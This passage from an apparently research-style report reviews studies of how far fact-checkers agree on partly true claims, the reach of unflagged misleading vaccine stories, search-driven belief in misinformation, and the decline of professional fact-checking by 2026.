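Two studies of American political fact-checking found that organisations agree less on partly true claims than on outright falsehoods. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. Only about one statement in ten had been checked by both. They agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on statements in the "half true" to "mostly false" range. An earlier version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), gives a kappa of 0.52 across the shared claims.

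Markowitz and colleagues compared the same two organisations' ratings of Donald Trump's statements during his first term as president. For the 109 statements that both had rated, the ratings had a correlation of 0.45. The two nearly always agreed on statements that PolitiFact rated "pants on fire", its term for ridiculous falsehoods, but the number of Pinocchios the *Post* gave half-true statements looked almost random. For example, the *Post* gave Trump's claim to have won awards for environmental protection the maximum of four Pinocchios, while PolitiFact rated it "half true" because he had once received an award for donating land.

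The choice of statements may hide further disagreement. The *Post*'s database, which listed only statements that the *Post* considered false or misleading, included about 80% of the statements that PolitiFact rated mostly false or worse, but only 65% of the half-true ones. The *Post* may have overlooked the missing half-true statements or considered them acceptable.

Some of the drop in agreement in the middle is to be expected on any scale, even if checkers are equally unsure about every claim. They can rate a half-true claim too high or too low, but they can only rate the worst falsehood too high.

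Lee and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion from a much larger comparison. They used a program to find Snopes claims from 2016 to 2022 that PolitiFact had also checked. Of the 749 matches, 521 (69.6%) had the same rating. They read the other 228 and sorted them by why the ratings differed.

| Reason for different ratings | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes has more kinds of rating | 98 |
| The organisations focused on different points | 59 |
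| The claims differed in a key detail | 57 |
| Snopes found a claim unproven and PolitiFact found it false | 13 |
| The ratings contradicted each other | 1 |

The researchers found only one real contradiction, over a claim about a column by the politician Ben Carson. He had written that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should lose their citizenship and face deportation, and the claim was that he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and rated the claim mostly true, while PolitiFact thought it could mean any American and rated it mostly false.

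The 57 claims with a different key detail were not true matches. For example, the program paired a claim that five people died in the 2021 Capitol riot with a claim that only one person did. The same weakness makes similarity scores unreliable for detecting minor misrepresentation. Without these 57, the share of identical ratings rises to 521 out of 692, or 75%.

The 59 differences in focus are harder to dismiss. One concerned a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise. Snopes rated it false because salaries hadn't changed since 2009, but PolitiFact rated it mostly false because the budgets for members' offices had gone up. They agreed on the facts but disagreed about how much credit the true part deserved. Checkers face the same question with any partly true story, so the figure of one contradiction in 749 overstates how well they agree on such stories.

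*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to testing how fact-checkers rate news stories. Three professional fact-checkers each researched the same 207 articles, which Facebook's systems had chosen largely because they seemed likely to be misleading or were spreading widely. The checkers labelled each article true, misleading, false or impossible to tell. All three agreed on 49.3% of the articles, only two agreed on 42.0%, and all three disagreed on 8.7%.

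When two of three checkers agree, only one of the three possible pairs matches. The chance that any two checkers agreed on an article was therefore

49.3% + 42.0% ÷ 3 ≈ 63%

Agreement between the fact-checkers had a kappa of 0.38, which corrects for the roughly 41% agreement expected by chance. Their ratings on a finer accuracy scale matched less closely for political articles (an average correlation of 0.56) than for others (0.69). If professionals often disagree about whole articles, a detector trained on one checker's labels will learn some of that person's judgement along with the facts.

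### Misleading stories that nobody flags

A partly true story can reach far more people than an outright falsehood if no fact-checker flags it. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated the consequences for COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. They measured how headlines from 130 vaccine stories each changed people's intention to get vaccinated. They then used a model to predict the effect of each of 13,206 links that circulated on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, and multiplied that effect by the link's views.

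Flagged misinformation was more persuasive per view, but it received only 8.7 million of 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%. According to CIDRAP, a health news service at the University of Minnesota, the flagged links lowered the intention to get vaccinated by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user. Unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

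The figure for flagged links is low mainly because their audience was small. Facebook had about 233 million American users, and the links received 8.7 million views, or about one view for every 27 users. In the experiments, false claims about the vaccine lowered vaccination intentions by about 1.5 points. Dividing this by 27 gives about 0.06 points, which is close to the published estimate.

The most-viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* article whose headline began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine". It received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) notes that the article itself acknowledged uncertainty about the cause of death. But the headline paired two true events and left readers to infer that one caused the other,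 much as a fact mismatch does.

Fact-checking outright falsehoods may still have been worthwhile despite the 46-fold difference. Facebook can reduce the reach of content that fact-checkers dispute, so flagged links might have had more views without the checks. The unflagged group also included accurate reports of real safety concerns, which fact-checkers would have had no reason to flag. The experiments measured whether people intended to get vaccinated, not whether they were vaccinated.

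True stories can also mislead because of what people use them for. In *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news for promoting potentially misleading narratives* (2025), Goel, Green and colleagues studied news links shared on Twitter between May 2018 and November 2021. They identified articles from mainstream outlets that were unusually popular with people who also shared fake news. They then used software to extract simple statements of who did what to whom, such as "vaccine cause shingles", and counted how many also appeared in fake news or in claims that fact-checkers had rated false.

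The articles popular with sharers of fake news averaged 0.94 such statements, compared with 0.58 for other articles from the same outlets. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the audience's politics. But the software doesn't judge whether a statement is true. One of the "potentially misleading" statements was that Russians hacked the Democratic National Committee, which American investigators had concluded was true. The results therefore show an overlap in subject matter and storyline, and only suggest that people were using the articles to mislead.

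Goel and colleagues' examples make the suggestion more convincing. Some people reintroduced old reports of particular vaccine failures to support claims about current vaccines, which is fact mismatch without a rewritten article. Another example is a *Washington Post* headline from 2022, "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". This was true, but vaccinated people were also the great majority of the population. Suppose that 80 of every 100 people are vaccinated and that an unvaccinated person is three times as likely to die. The vaccinated share of deaths is then

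80 × 1 ÷ (80 × 1 + 20 × 3) ≈ 57%

although the vaccine cuts each person's risk by two-thirds. The *Post* later changed the headline. A fact-checker who rated the original would have had to choose between confirming a true number and condemning the conclusion that many readers drew from it.

Neither study examines AI-written text, and both use data from before ChatGPT. They show that true or partly true stories can spread widely without a warning, but they don't show that stories like those in MANYFAKE would.

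### Searching online can make matters worse

Readers who find no fact-check can look a story up themselves, but in five experiments this made them more likely to believe false or misleading articles. For *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) asked Americans to rate popular recent articles as true, as false or misleading, or as impossible to determine. Six professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and the researchers treated their most common answer as correct. Two experiments compared people told to search with a separate group given no such instruction. In the other three, the same people rated an article before and after searching.

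The table shows how much searching changed the share of "true" ratings, in percentage points.

| Experiment | Comparison | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New articles | Separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. New articles | Before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 |
| 3. Same articles, 3–6 months later | Before and after | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. New articles on COVID-19 | Before and after | +6.7 | +3.0 |
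| 5. New articles, with searches recorded | Separate groups | +10.7 | +15 |

The increases for true articles in the second and fourth experiments were not statistically significant. In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly rejected an article changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly accepted one changed to "false or misleading".

The first and fifth experiments are less discouraging, because belief in true articles rose at least as much as belief in false ones. Searching seems to have made people more trusting in general. These two experiments also provide stronger evidence about the effect of searching, since the other three had no group that rated an article twice without a search. Some people in those three may have changed their minds simply because they rated the article again.

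Aslett and colleagues think the cause is data voids, which are topics or search terms with little reliable coverage. Searching for these returns unreliable sites that seem to confirm the story. In the fifth experiment, 38% of people who looked up a false or misleading article saw at least one unreliable news site in Google's top ten results, compared with 15% for true articles. Belief in false articles rose among people who saw a substantial share of unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones.

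Searches for an article's headline or web address returned an unreliable site 77% of the time, compared with 21% for other searches. One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Among searches containing "famine", 63% of those that also included "engineered" returned an unreliable site, while none of the others did. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to search for the exact headline, and they may also have judged the results differently. The researchers therefore don't treat the link between unreliable results and belief as proof that the results caused the belief.

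The experiments grouped false and misleading articles together, so they don't show whether partly true stories have a larger effect. Such stories probably have some effect even without a data void, because a reader who finds accurate reports of the Mill Road vote may also believe the claim about the ten piers.

Asking a chatbot instead could help, but perhaps only while people keep using it. EU DisinfoLab's *AI Disinfo Hub*, a collection of news and research, describes a month-long study by the MIT Media Lab in which debating with a chatbot immediately improved people's accuracy by 21%. By the fourth week, their accuracy without the chatbot had fallen 15.3% below its starting level, largely because they missed more fabricated content.

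### Professional checking in late 2026

Fact-checking organisations are losing money and slowly becoming fewer. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active projects worldwide on 1 June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Ten projects started in 2025 and more than 30 stopped. *The Washington Post* dropped its Fact Checker column after its longtime author left in July 2025, so nobody can repeat Lim's comparison on new statements. In a survey of more than 100 fact-checking organisations, three-quarters described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis.

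One reason human fact-checkers struggle with partly true stories is that Meta decided in January 2025 to end its US fact-checking programme, which had paid professionals to rate posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta replaced it with a system like Community Notes on X, in which users write explanations that appear below posts. Ryan reports that fact-checkers outside the United States feared similar cuts. Nearly 160 projects worldwide took part in Meta's programme in early 2025, and participants in one survey received an average of about 45% of their revenue from Meta.

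One advantage of notes for partly true stories is that their writers can supply a missing fact without choosing a rating. Someone could add a note below the Alden story explaining that the inspection found corrosion in two piers. But that person would have to know this and notice the error, and few people outside the town would.

Ordinary users can also judge articles well as a group. In a study by Allen, Arechar and colleagues, politically balanced groups of 26 people rated articles from only the headline, opening and source name. Their ratings separated articles that most professional fact-checkers rated true from the rest with an AUC-ROC of 86%. The score fell to between 74% and 78% on articles where the fact-checkers disagreed, so crowds had trouble with many of the same stories. These results may not carry over to notes systems, where users choose what to write about, because the researchers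 assigned the articles at random.

Newsrooms use AI mainly to help people find and process claims. Full Fact's tools monitor about 350,000 sentences a day on major social platforms and flag possible falsehoods for human review, according to EU DisinfoLab. Like other sentence-by-sentence checks, these tools would probably miss a fact mismatch.

Fact-checkers' use of generative AI varies even between neighbouring countries. Dierickx, Lindén and Dang-Nguyen reported in *Part of the problem and part of the solution* (about 2025) that Finnish fact-checkers were experimenting with it for data analysis and finding information. Danish fact-checkers did not allow it for gathering evidence but used it for tasks such as translating emails, and Swedish fact-checkers hardly used it. These habits may have changed since, as the models have improved a great deal.

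European fact-checkers report a growing amount of AI-made content, but say little about partly true articles. Dierickx and colleagues reported that only about 1.3% of fact-checks in the network of the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded body, mentioned AI. In its October 2025 brief, the 55-member network reported a record level of AI-generated disinformation. In a 2026 interview with the EESC, an EU advisory committee, the network's coordinator, Tommaso Canetta, gave only images and videos as examples, including fake videos of Ukrainian soldiers surrendering and of Venezuelans celebrating in the streets. A slightly altered news report is much harder to recognise as AI-made, so such reports could be missing from these counts even if they were common.

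Canetta thinks AI tools for detecting disinformation are not yet reliable enough. He suggests that if checking every falsehood becomes impossible, fact-checkers should at least make a strong effort to verify what is true. In Alden, a verified summary of the inspection would help readers with the minor misrepresentation and the fact mismatch by correcting the number of piers and showing how serious the corrosion was, but it would not help with the invented dismissal of Helen Marsh.
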